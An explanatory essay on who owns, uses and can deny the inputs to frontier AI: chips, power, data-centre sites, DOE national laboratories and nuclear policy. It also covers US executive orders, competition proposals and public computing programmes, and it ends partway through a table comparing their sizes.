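# Who controls the inputs to frontier AI: national laboratories, energy supply, small modular reactors and chips

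## What frontier AI runs on: chips, electricity and sites

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The few companies that develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, depend on computing capacity, usually called compute. They need hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, as much electricity as a city uses, and sites where the chips can be installed and powered. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimated that AI computing worldwide was drawing tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, comparable to New York state's peak demand, with a large share of that power used in the United States.

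The chips do two kinds of work. Training is the long calculation in which a model learns patterns from data, and for a recent frontier model it takes around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Inference is the running of the finished model to answer a request, at roughly 10¹⁴ operations per response. A trillion responses therefore need about as much calculation as one training run. That sounds remote until one spreads it over ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users, at a thousand responses each. Developers also spend heavily on experiments that never become products. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated that OpenAI's compute in 2025 went in roughly equal parts to research and training on one side and inference on the other. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI computing, and much of what outsiders know about the subject comes from its estimates.)

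### From chip design to power plant

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, earned $193.7 billion in data-centre revenue in the year to January 2026, but its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting Proxy Statement and Form 10-K* (2026) lists as a risk its reliance on other firms to manufacture, assemble, package and test its products. AMD also designs chips for sale, while Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres.

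The next step, fabrication, is far more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips. TSMC prints the circuits that do the calculating onto silicon wafers about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory fast enough to keep those circuits busy, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. About eight weeks before shipment, TSMC joins the circuits and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

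Supply is tighter at some of these steps than at others. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together consumed over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, because makers of phones and PCs use the same wafer lines. A chip designer short of wafers could therefore outbid a phone maker, while one short of memory had to wait for someone to build more capacity. To speed this up, major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

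Finished chips go into servers, and servers go into racks. One standard Nvidia rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid coolant through metal plates fixed to the chips. A large AI data centre contains many such racks and the equipment to cool and power them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, as an 875-acre plot, with construction and equipment costing $32 billion and building taking around two years.

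Such a site usually belongs to a hyperscaler, one of the biggest data-centre companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, by some definitions, Oracle. Smaller specialist clouds such as CoreWeave also own a good deal. Epoch AI notes that outside investors hold part of some sites through joint ventures or special purpose vehicles (companies set up to hold a single asset), and that a wholly owned cluster may still serve as collateral for a loan. Much of the money has come from the hyperscalers' own earnings, but the spending is straining them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes capital spending on AI as approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026 and absorbing most of the operating profit of the hyperscalers leading the construction.

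A data centre can buy electricity over the public grid from plants that utilities and independent power companies own, or it can take power from a plant on its own side of the grid connection, which is called behind the meter. Many do both. The Abilene plan was to start with natural gas burned on site and add a grid connection later.

Government regulates nearly every step. The US Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors. State regulators and grid operators oversee the terms on which large users connect to the grid. Environmental law can also determine engineering choices. Under the Clean Air Act, a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces heavy permitting requirements. A gigawatt of diesel generators could pass that threshold within hours, so diesel remains a backup.

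The price of electricity probably matters less than one might expect. Electricity costs little compared with the chips it powers, and Ostrovsky reasons that operators who can pay for the hardware can probably pay for power too. If Ostrovsky is right, builders compete more for early access to power and permits than for low tariffs. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days by installing gas turbines, and nitrogen dioxide levels rose in nearby Memphis neighbourhoods.

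### Gigawatts, gigawatt-hours and chips

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a machine uses electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (a billion watts) uses one gigawatt-hour in an hour and 8,760 gigawatt-hours in a year. Seattle uses about 9,000 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of about one gigawatt. Bills and emissions depend on how much energy a site uses, but the industry describes sites by power because peak draw determines how large a grid connection or power plant they need.

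Converting gigawatts into a number of chips requires a common unit, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision kind common in AI, divided by that of Nvidia's H100.

OpenAI makes a good worked case because it has published its power figures. Its finance chief, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gave them as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI puts the company's compute at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Then

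1,900,000 kilowatts ÷ 1,740,000 H100-equivalents ≈ 1.1 kilowatts each.

At 1.1 kilowatts each, a gigawatt powered roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% chance that OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts means the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. If so, the 1.1 kilowatts covers servers and networking but not cooling and other building loads, and the sites as a whole would need more than 1.9 gigawatts. The documentation allows for a total between 1.1 and 1.7 times the equipment's draw, which would mean roughly 2.1 to 3.2 gigawatts.

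The average also hides large differences between chips, as the same documentation makes clear:

| Chip | Equipment power per chip (watts) | H100-equivalents per chip | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 | 1.00 | 1,453 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 0.66 | about 1,330 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | about 830 |

With a fixed supply of power, a company gets about 75% more computing from GB200s than from H100s. Power and chips are therefore partial substitutes, and a buyer with early access to the newest chips needs fewer gigawatts for the same work.

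The calculation is partly circular. Epoch AI derived its chip count from OpenAI's power figure, using Nvidia's sales to guess which chips OpenAI had, so dividing power by chips mostly gives back the power use of the assumed mix. The count's 90% interval is also wide, from 1.25 to 2.19 million. But a separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, gives 1.64 million, which is close enough to Epoch AI's count to make 1.1 kilowatts a usable rule of thumb for that year. Later fleets, with newer chips, should need less.

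Many plans for powering AI now include small modular reactors (SMRs). The International Atomic Energy Agency's *What are Small Modular Reactors (SMRs)?* defines them as reactors that produce up to 300 megawatts of electricity per unit, about a third of the output of a traditional reactor. They are called modular because their main components are made in a factory and shipped to the site for assembly. The World Nuclear Association's *Small Modular Reactors* describes the hope that series production will lower costs and shorten construction. One 300-megawatt unit could run about 275,000 H100-equivalents at the 2025 ratio, not counting cooling, and OpenAI's computing equipment at the end of 2025 would have needed seven such units.

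### Leading with other people's chips

OpenAI owns very little of the hardware behind those figures. It rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, mostly on multi-year contracts. Even so, Epoch AI's median estimates are that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind 1.58 million, though the intervals overlap too much to say with confidence which was using more. DeepMind's parent, Google, owns far more chips than DeepMind uses. It rents some to outside customers, including Anthropic, and uses others for search and advertising.

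Friar described renting as a choice, a way of "keeping the balance sheet light, partnering rather than owning", with money committed in stages as demand appears. A young company could hardly have bought all this equipment outright, and a rented chip trains a model as well as one the developer owns. But renting makes the developer depend on suppliers and make commitments years ahead. Public announcements are easy to misread because they often refer to these commitments rather than running capacity. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reported that the company had passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States, more than five times what it had running a few months earlier, but most of that capacity had yet to be built.

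### National laboratories

The US government has its own computing and sites, many of them at the 17 national laboratories of the Department of Energy (DOE). Federal employees run only one of these laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, as Anderson explains in *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*. The government owns the other 16 but hires contractors to operate them.

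The arrangement dates from the Second World War, when Los Alamos and Oak Ridge worked on the atomic bomb and the government wanted scientists it could not easily recruit under civil service rules. Contractors are free of many federal limits on pay and hiring. These 16 laboratories are legally federally funded research and development centres, which Gallo (2026) describes for Congress in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. Such a centre does long-term work that neither its sponsoring agency nor an ordinary contractor could do as well. It may see sensitive government and company data, but in return must stay free of conflicts of interest and may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

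Under a management and operating contract, the government sets the research objectives and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles day-to-day operations, according to the Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the contractor is UT-Battelle, a company formed by the University of Tennessee and the non-profit Battelle Memorial Institute. It took over in 2000, and its present term ends in March 2030, according to the department's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026). Stanford University runs the SLAC laboratory in California, and a Honeywell company runs Sandia. Terms last up to five years, and the department can renew them, sometimes for decades. Battelle, for example, has operated Pacific Northwest National Laboratory since the mid-1960s.

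How much freedom the contractor has is disputed. An on-site federal field office supervises each laboratory. Gallo cites a 2013 report by three think tanks, from both left and right, which complained that hundreds of field office officials regulated research "by proxy". Against that complaint, she notes a long record of security lapses and that the Government Accountability Office still classifies some of the department's largest contracts as high-risk. Either way, the contractor does not own the laboratory. When the department gave the contract for the Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility to a new company, SURATech, in March 2026, the facility remained federal property.

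### Three meanings of control

People who argue over who "controls" AI's inputs often mean different things by the word, which has three senses here. A party owns an input if it holds title to it, or a large enough share to decide its future. It has the use of an input if it can run its own work on it. It can deny an input if it can keep others from getting it.

The three can belong to different parties. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, owns the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, but Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of it and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. This gives Anthropic the use of about 300,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1, and no rival can use them while the lease runs. A company's use of chips can also be limited. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, OpenAI may have no power to move the chips to research.

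A government can block access to an input it does not own. In December 2024 Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers, and new US export controls then nearly closed that market, although the US government owned neither the factories nor the memory. Smuggling limits this power, and Epoch AI keeps a separate estimate of the Nvidia chips that smugglers have brought into China.

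Some people want the US government to use its land, laboratories and permits to help private companies build as fast as they can, because they think national strength depends on it. Others fear this would entrench the few firms that already hold or rent most of the compute, and want competition rules and public computing to spread it more widely. Still others see the scarcity of chips and power as useful, because a government that can withhold them has a means of overseeing how developers use them.

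## The case for federal help to private builders

The Trump administration wants the federal government to use its land, permits, laboratories and nuclear approvals to help private companies build AI data centres. Energy Secretary Chris Wright made the case in July 2026, when he announced a data centre campus on his department's land at Paducah, Kentucky. He said the government was using its assets to add power generation, create jobs and "ensure the United States wins the AI race". The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment there at more than $100 billion.

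Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, attached a condition at a White House ceremony in March 2026, saying that AI leadership should never leave Americans unable to pay their electricity bills. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) collects his remarks with endorsements from builders and utilities. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, welcomed "the certainty we need to keep up the momentum". Southern Company, a utility group in the Southeast, said that it was already combining rapid growth with lower bills for existing customers. Builders stand to gain sites and quicker approvals from this policy, and utilities stand to gain very large customers. Their promises about other people's bills therefore need outside evidence, though their stake in the policy is no reason to dismiss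 their argument.

The argument has five premises:

1. Staying ahead of China in AI is a matter of national security.
2. The country that builds data centres and power plants fastest will stay ahead.
3. Only private companies can raise enough money to build them.
4. Federal sites and approvals remove delays that companies cannot remove themselves.
5. Companies that bring their own power can grow without raising other customers' bills.

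If all five hold, the government should remove obstacles to construction and let companies finance and own what they build. It could still legally deny them land and permits, but it would use its control over both mainly to speed up their projects.

### From federal leases to a voluntary pledge

President Joe Biden began this line of policy six days before he left office, with Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It told the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites that they could lease for frontier AI data centres, with a target of full operation by the end of 2027. An executive order can direct how federal agencies use powers that Congress has already granted, but it cannot change a statute.

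Tenants would own what they built, but they had to pay every cost, including market rent, environmental reviews and new transmission lines. They also had to secure enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour. They had to let the government's AI Safety Institute help evaluate the models they developed there, and plan to offer spare computing to startups on non-discriminatory terms. The departments would consult the attorney general about competition when choosing tenants, and were to accept at least one joint bid from small or medium-sized organisations if any qualified.

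President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14299 of May 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), told the energy secretary to use his own authority to approve privately funded reactors on department land, including reactors to power AI. The goal was to have one running within 30 months, by November 2027. Private projects there could draw on a reserve of at least 20 metric tons of HALEU, the more highly enriched uranium that many new designs need. The order also started a process for designating AI data centres at department sites as critical defence facilities. The main legal consequence is that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would have no direct role in reactors that the Energy and Defense departments authorise, according to an administration official quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to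 overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

For ordinary commercial reactors, Trump ordered changes at the NRC itself. Executive Order 14300, the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), called for a decision on any new reactor within 18 months and a rewrite of the commission's rules in the same period. It set a goal of raising US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. Binding rules have followed:

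- In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a licensing framework for reactors of any type or size. Congress had already required it, and Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* puts its completion about 21 months ahead of the legal deadline.
- In October the commission let applicants reuse test data from Energy and Defense department reactor projects, as FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* describes.
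- In November it set deadlines for contested licensing hearings. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, they apply to proceedings noticed from 3 December 2026.

Another of the May orders set a goal of three test reactors reaching criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump's Directive* (2026) reports that four did. The first, built by the startup Antares, reached criticality at zero power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *INL hosts talk of nuclear successes, next criticalities* (2026). A zero-power test produces almost no heat, so it is good evidence that the department can authorise a reactor quickly but says very little about when reactors will supply data centres.

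In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, which recommended a larger grid, federal land for data centres and exemptions from environmental review. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights* notes that the plan is not binding. But on the day it was published, Trump also signed Executive Order 14318, the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which revoked Biden's order. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the revocation by saying that Biden had burdened builders on federal land with "pages of DEI and climate requirements".

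The replacement covers far more than federal land. A data centre, power project or chip factory qualifies if its sponsor has committed $500 million or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio, 100 megawatts runs roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller projects qualify if they serve a national security purpose or a cabinet secretary designates them. Agencies must look for environmental exemptions that could cover qualifying projects, and may put those projects on a public timetable for faster permits. The Commerce Department is to arrange financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that the aid alone does not trigger a federal environmental review.

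The revocation of Biden's lease terms took effect immediately, but how much of the rest has legal effect depends on later steps. Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development*, another law firm's analysis, warned that many parts require changes to existing regulations, which take a long time and invite lawsuits.

Trump brought the national laboratories into the policy in November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the Energy Department to combine laboratory supercomputers, scientific data and commercial cloud systems into one research platform. Under the order, companies that want to work with the laboratories should get standard agreements that set out who owns the resulting inventions. The order provided no new money, because only Congress can appropriate it.

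On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They promised to "build, bring, or buy" new power for their data centres and to pay for the grid upgrades these require. They agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and to pay for the power built for them whether or not they used it. They also promised to hire locally and, where possible, to make their backup generators available during shortages. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) made the pledge national policy but set no penalty for breaking it. In July more than 200 utilities, developers, cooperatives and states joined. The pledge now covers 80% of the power delivered to US homes and businesses, according to the White House's *President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects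 Consumers* (2026).

The terms for builders changed a good deal over those fourteen months:

| | January 2025 order | July 2025 order | March 2026 pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Leased federal sites | Large projects on any land | Signatories' data centres |
| Power | New clean supply, matched hourly | No clean-power rule | Any new or additional supply |
| Cost | Tenant pays everything | Federal aid possible | Company pays for power and grid upgrades |
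| Startups | Access to spare computing | No term | No term |
| Model evaluation | Agreement with AI Safety Institute | No term | No term |

Biden required builders at a few sites to cover their own costs as a condition of their leases. Trump dropped that condition and later obtained a similar promise for many more data centres, but it cannot be enforced through a lease.

### How well the premises hold up

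Both presidents accepted that AI leadership matters to national security. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens with a "race to achieve global dominance", and Biden's order referred to keeping powerful systems out of adversaries' hands. They differed on the terms of federal help, since Biden thought security required evaluating tenants' models. A race may be a reason to build quickly but not to remove every condition. The urgency of the help is also in some doubt, because the plan's full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), ranks the United States first in data centre construction, computing hardware and models.

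The administration replies that this lead will not last, because American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. Whether that matters depends on which input limits Chinese developers. If they have ample power but too few chips, export controls protect the American lead more than new gas plants in Kentucky do. It would help to know how closely the gap between the two countries' best models follows the gap in their computing capacity, and which input runs short first in each country.

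The premise about speed has a similar problem. A permit does not relieve the shortage of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and xAI started quickly in Memphis without a federal site. Supporters answer that such cases are exceptions. The Action Plan calls it "almost impossible" to build at the necessary speed under existing rules, and Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the nuclear operator Constellation, complained at the signing of the May 2025 orders that "we're wasting too much time on permitting".

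Both are probably right, but about different plants. Gas turbines can be installed within months, while a reactor cannot start without a licence or an equivalent federal authorisation. A tally of delayed gigawatts by cause (permits, grid connections, turbines, chips or money) would settle the matter. The government's public permitting timetable could supply part of that tally, but only for the projects that agencies list there.

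Private builders have a strong case on capital. Investors plan to spend more than $100 billion at Paducah alone, while the Department of Energy offered $293 million in its 2026 call for Genesis Mission research proposals. No federal programme described here comes close to the companies' spending. But if they can raise this much, it is fair to ask why Trump's permitting order also offers them loans, grants and tax incentives. Some of the money is also not private in the ordinary sense. AP reported in March 2026 that a planned 10-gigawatt data centre campus at Portsmouth, Ohio, included $33.3 billion in Japanese funding for gas generation, under a trade agreement between the US and Japanese governments.

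The need for private capital also doesn't settle what the public should receive in return for a scarce site. Biden asked builders for clean power and some computing for startups. The Trump administration regards such terms as burdens on construction, and a builder with other options might refuse them. Trump revoked Biden's order before any tenant had built under it, so nobody knows how many would have accepted. Offering similar sites competitively, with and without public-access terms, would show what those terms cost.

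Early evidence only partly supports the claim that federal sites remove delay. Paducah already has transmission capacity, water, fibre-optic connections and vacant land, which a builder elsewhere might wait years for. The department asked for offers in November 2025 and announced its choice of developers eight months later, but it expects construction to finish only in 2031. Projects on federal land also remain subject to state utility regulators and voters. Kentucky's regulator must still approve the power agreement, and Ohio residents filed a petition for a statewide vote on banning very large data centres days before the Portsmouth announcement.

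The 2031 date covers a 1.8-gigawatt campus and 2 gigawatts of new gas generation, and parts of the project may open earlier, so comparing it with OpenAI's two-year build at Abilene would be misleading. It would be fairer to compare the dates of first power at Paducah and Portsmouth with those at private campuses of similar size that started at about the same time.

Faster nuclear approval carries its own risk. Sceptics of the October rule on reusing test data included the Union of Concerned Scientists and New York's state energy research agency. Opponents argued that the rule could weaken independent civilian review, partly because some of the military data may be classified. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that no safety requirement had changed. Those reviews require enough staff. NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that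 the staff who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions. It would help to know how often reviewers still find faults in the reused data, and whether they meet the 18-month limit without deferring questions.

The promise to spare other customers, one premise of this case, is hard to enforce. The law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* describes the pledge as a commitment by the industry itself in place of new statutory mandates. In *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge*, Colman, Miller and Long (2026) reported on the day of the signing that energy market experts did not expect the pledge to shield households. WABE's *Trump claims deal on data centers will lower electricity prices* (2026) quotes Trump as saying of the companies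 that "they need some PR help".

Kratsios answered the worry about enforcement by saying the signatories were making themselves accountable to the president and the public. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that companies that pay for grid upgrades and sell spare power back will bring prices down. He contrasted this with Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban new data centres. Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group that favours lower taxes and less regulation, saw the lack of compulsion as an advantage because each company could choose whether to build plants, pay for upgrades or negotiate rates.

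The White House also cites utility agreements with projected savings, such as at least $1.4 billion over 15 years for NiSource customers in Indiana. Forecasts made before a plant is running cannot show who will pay if it costs more than planned or if the data centre closes early. Outsiders will be able to tell from the contracts and the rates that state regulators approve, if regulators publish enough of the terms.

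## The case for spreading control: competition rules and public computing

An American electric utility generally has to serve anyone in its territory who asks, at rates that state regulators approve. Companies that rent out AI chips have no such duty, so they can choose their customers, charge each a different price and keep the best hardware for themselves. Some critics want to change this by law, while others want governments or universities to own chips or at least reserve time on them.

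Many advocates want both competition rules and public computing. *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) quotes a proposal that defined public AI as "publicly-provided, -owned and -operated layers in the AI tech stack" together with "public utility-style regulation". Regulation limits an owner's power to refuse or disadvantage a rival, while public computing leaves private owners alone and gives people access to chips they could not otherwise afford. A country that regulated every cloud company could therefore still have no chips for its universities to use.

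### Rules for private owners

The economic worry is that training costs favour large sellers. Suppose a model costs F to train and c to run for each answer. A company that sells q answers has an average cost of F/q + c. If two companies split the same market equally and each trains its own model, their average cost rises to 2F/q + c. A bigger seller can therefore charge less than a smaller one and still have more money left for its next training run. *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* (Marty and Warin, 2025) describes a feedback loop of this kind, which tends towards oligopoly. The loop is stronger while more compute keeps producing better models.

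Customers have a further reason to worry when their cloud company also develops models. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and owns DeepMind, Anthropic's rival, so it has an incentive to charge Anthropic more or to give DeepMind the newest chips first. Anthropic can bargain because it has other suppliers, but a startup with one cloud contract probably can't.

Long before computing, thinkers in the antimonopoly tradition worried that a company that controls something everyone needs has a kind of unelected governing power over the people who depend on it. The American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman apply that tradition to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) and look for remedies in the law of railways, telephones and electricity. The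 Open Markets Institute, a Washington group that campaigns against monopoly, also wants governments to treat cloud computing as a utility.

Advocates of this approach draw mainly on four kinds of rule:

- Merger control lets an authority block a deal or attach conditions to it. Advocates want it to reach partnerships too, because a cloud company can gain influence over a developer through investments and exclusive contracts without buying it.
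- Structural separation would stop one company from owning both a cloud and a model developer. Congress did something similar in 1906, when it forbade railways to haul most goods that they had produced themselves.
- Non-discrimination would make a cloud company offer rivals the same prices and terms as its own model business.
- A duty to serve, which is the core of common-carrier law, would forbid a cloud company with free capacity to turn away a customer who can pay.

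Competition law already has a doctrine that resembles the last two. A dominant company must sometimes share an "essential facility", an asset that its rivals cannot do without. AI chips fit the doctrine awkwardly because the EU's Court of Justice, in its Bronner judgment of 1998, required access to be indispensable, and a developer refused by one cloud provider can usually try another. Marty and Warin therefore call such assets "quasi-essential", meaning that a rival can operate without them but will offer a worse product. They cite the court's Android Auto judgment of February 2025 for the idea that this loss of quality may justify a duty to share.

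American courts would be harder to persuade. The Supreme Court said in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that it had never recognised an essential facilities doctrine, so utility-style duties in the United States would probably need a new statute.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, is more cautious in its work on AI infrastructure. It finds high barriers to entry at many levels of the supply chain, several highly concentrated layers and a growing number of exclusive arrangements. At this early stage, it gives priority to advocacy, deterrence and merger control. It also recommends that governments consider rules set in advance, such as requiring systems to work together, in case existing powers prove too weak.

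The OECD also observes that competition authorities have mostly studied clouds and models, and much less the steps further up the supply chain. This is a serious gap because memory and advanced packaging are among the steps where supply is tightest. Authorities have opened only a few investigations so far.

Another OECD warning is that government support can strengthen firms that are already strong, which applies directly to the loans and tax incentives in Trump's permitting order. The OECD also warns that so much construction invites bid rigging. Contractors would secretly agree who wins a job, and hyperscalers would be among the victims.

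### What the rules might cost

The cost formula also supplies the main argument against breaking up companies. Two companies that each train a model pay F twice between them. If large clusters also cost less per chip to run, having a few big owners may be efficient. The traditional reply is that an industry with such costs should be regulated like a utility, because competition cannot keep its prices down.

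Training runs and data centres each have economies of scale, but one company does not need to own both to achieve them. OpenAI rents nearly all of its compute, so a rule separating their ownership might lose less efficiency than cloud companies would claim. But the success of renting also weakens the case for the rule, because OpenAI and Anthropic became leading AI developers by renting compute, partly from companies that compete with them.

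Evidence of harm would therefore have to come from smaller developers, whom suppliers have less reason to court. The Star's *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI 'grid'* (2026) describes a "tiny group" with the money and connections to get large amounts of compute, while other organisations are left out. Those organisations could be left out because suppliers treat them unfairly or just because compute is expensive, and non-discrimination rules can fix only the unfair treatment.

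Some economists think the barriers will fade without new rules. Marty and Warin cite Abbott and Marar, who expect better algorithms, synthetic data and small, well-targeted models to let newcomers compete. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, strengthened that view in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing than its American rivals. Marty and Warin reply that such efficiency reduces newcomers' disadvantage but doesn't remove it. They are probably right, since large firms can copy an efficient method and run it on more chips.

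Rules might also slow construction. A cloud company builds partly so that its own models have priority, and lenders finance sites on the strength of long leases. A customer who could demand space at any time would have little reason to sign years ahead. A general duty to serve carries the most risk, whereas merger review does not delay construction and a non-discrimination rule could exempt existing leases. Such a duty would also be hard to run in a shortage, when somebody must decide who waits. Even a right to equal terms does little for a small buyer when no capacity is left. FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda* quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, telling investors in November 2025 that "the clouds are sold out".

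### Public computing programmes

*Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) bases the case for public computing on public goods, such as scientific knowledge, which everyone can use without leaving less for others. A university earns little from the knowledge it produces, so it cannot outbid a company for chips. This would be true even in a perfectly competitive market, so the argument does not depend on the case for competition rules.

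The main US programme of this kind is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR mostly distributes computing that others provide, giving researchers time on federal supercomputers and cloud credits donated by companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

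In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a lasting operations centre for NAIRR. The award covers coordination, a national portal and user support, but not buying infrastructure (GrantExec, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*). NSF has also announced $100 million for up to ten regional hubs. Its share of the hub funding also goes to coordination and training, and it looks to states, universities, companies and philanthropists to pool resources for the machines.

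Bills in Congress would give NAIRR a firmer legal basis. Two Republican and two Democratic senators reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in April 2026 (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans*, 2026). The House Science Committee has approved its own version (House Science Committee Republicans, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act*, 2026).

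California's CalCompute has a more ambitious design but no machines. The statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, calls for a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", inside the University of California if possible. A consortium of 14 academics, union representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts is meant to plan it. But the section takes effect only when the legislature appropriates money, and the state left CalCompute out of its budget in May 2026.

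An independent group then formed a consortium itself, with the state agency's approval, and plans to report by 1 January 2027, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). *CalCompute framework report research funding*, posted on the funding site Manifund, is an appeal by the report's writers for donations to fund their work. In November the agency recommended a publicly owned CalCompute, funded by a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verifiers. Meanwhile, the state has negotiated half-price access to Anthropic's Claude for its agencies.

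Europe is spending far more. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large computing sites for training and running models. The EU could give four of them up to €500 million each and the other three up to €1 billion each. Participating countries are to match this total of up to €5 billion, and the Commission expects at least another €20 billion from private investors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

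The gigafactories are closer to reserved computing than to public ownership. Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies will build the sites, and the EU and member states will buy time on them. Bidding closed on 12 November. The Commission expects to choose winners by early 2027, and each site should start work within 18 months of signing its contract. Europe also has publicly funded supercomputers under EuroHPC, a programme with a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Researchers use these for free, and companies can take part if they publish their results.

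The UK government plans to make its AI Research Resource, a group of public computers for researchers, twenty times larger by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. When the plan was made, the resource's largest machine was Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The government has also set aside up to £750 million more for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

### How large the public share is

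Nagar and Eaves put NAIRR's capacity in mid-2025 at 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion operations a second, and equate this with roughly 5,000 H100 chips. Their conversion implies 754 trillion operations a second per chip, which fits 16-bit arithmetic. At the 8-bit precision of the H100-equivalent, an H100 reaches about 1,979 trillion. If the 3.77 exaFLOPS is already an 8-bit figure, then

3,770,000 trillion ÷ 1,979 trillion ≈ 1,900 H100-equivalents.

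Even the higher figure of 5,000 would fit in about 28 of Nvidia's standard racks. OpenAI was using roughly 350 times as much at the end of 2025. The European and British plans are larger, though they are still plans:

| Programme | Approximate H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, 2025 | 1,900 to 5,000 | 3.77 exaFLOPS |
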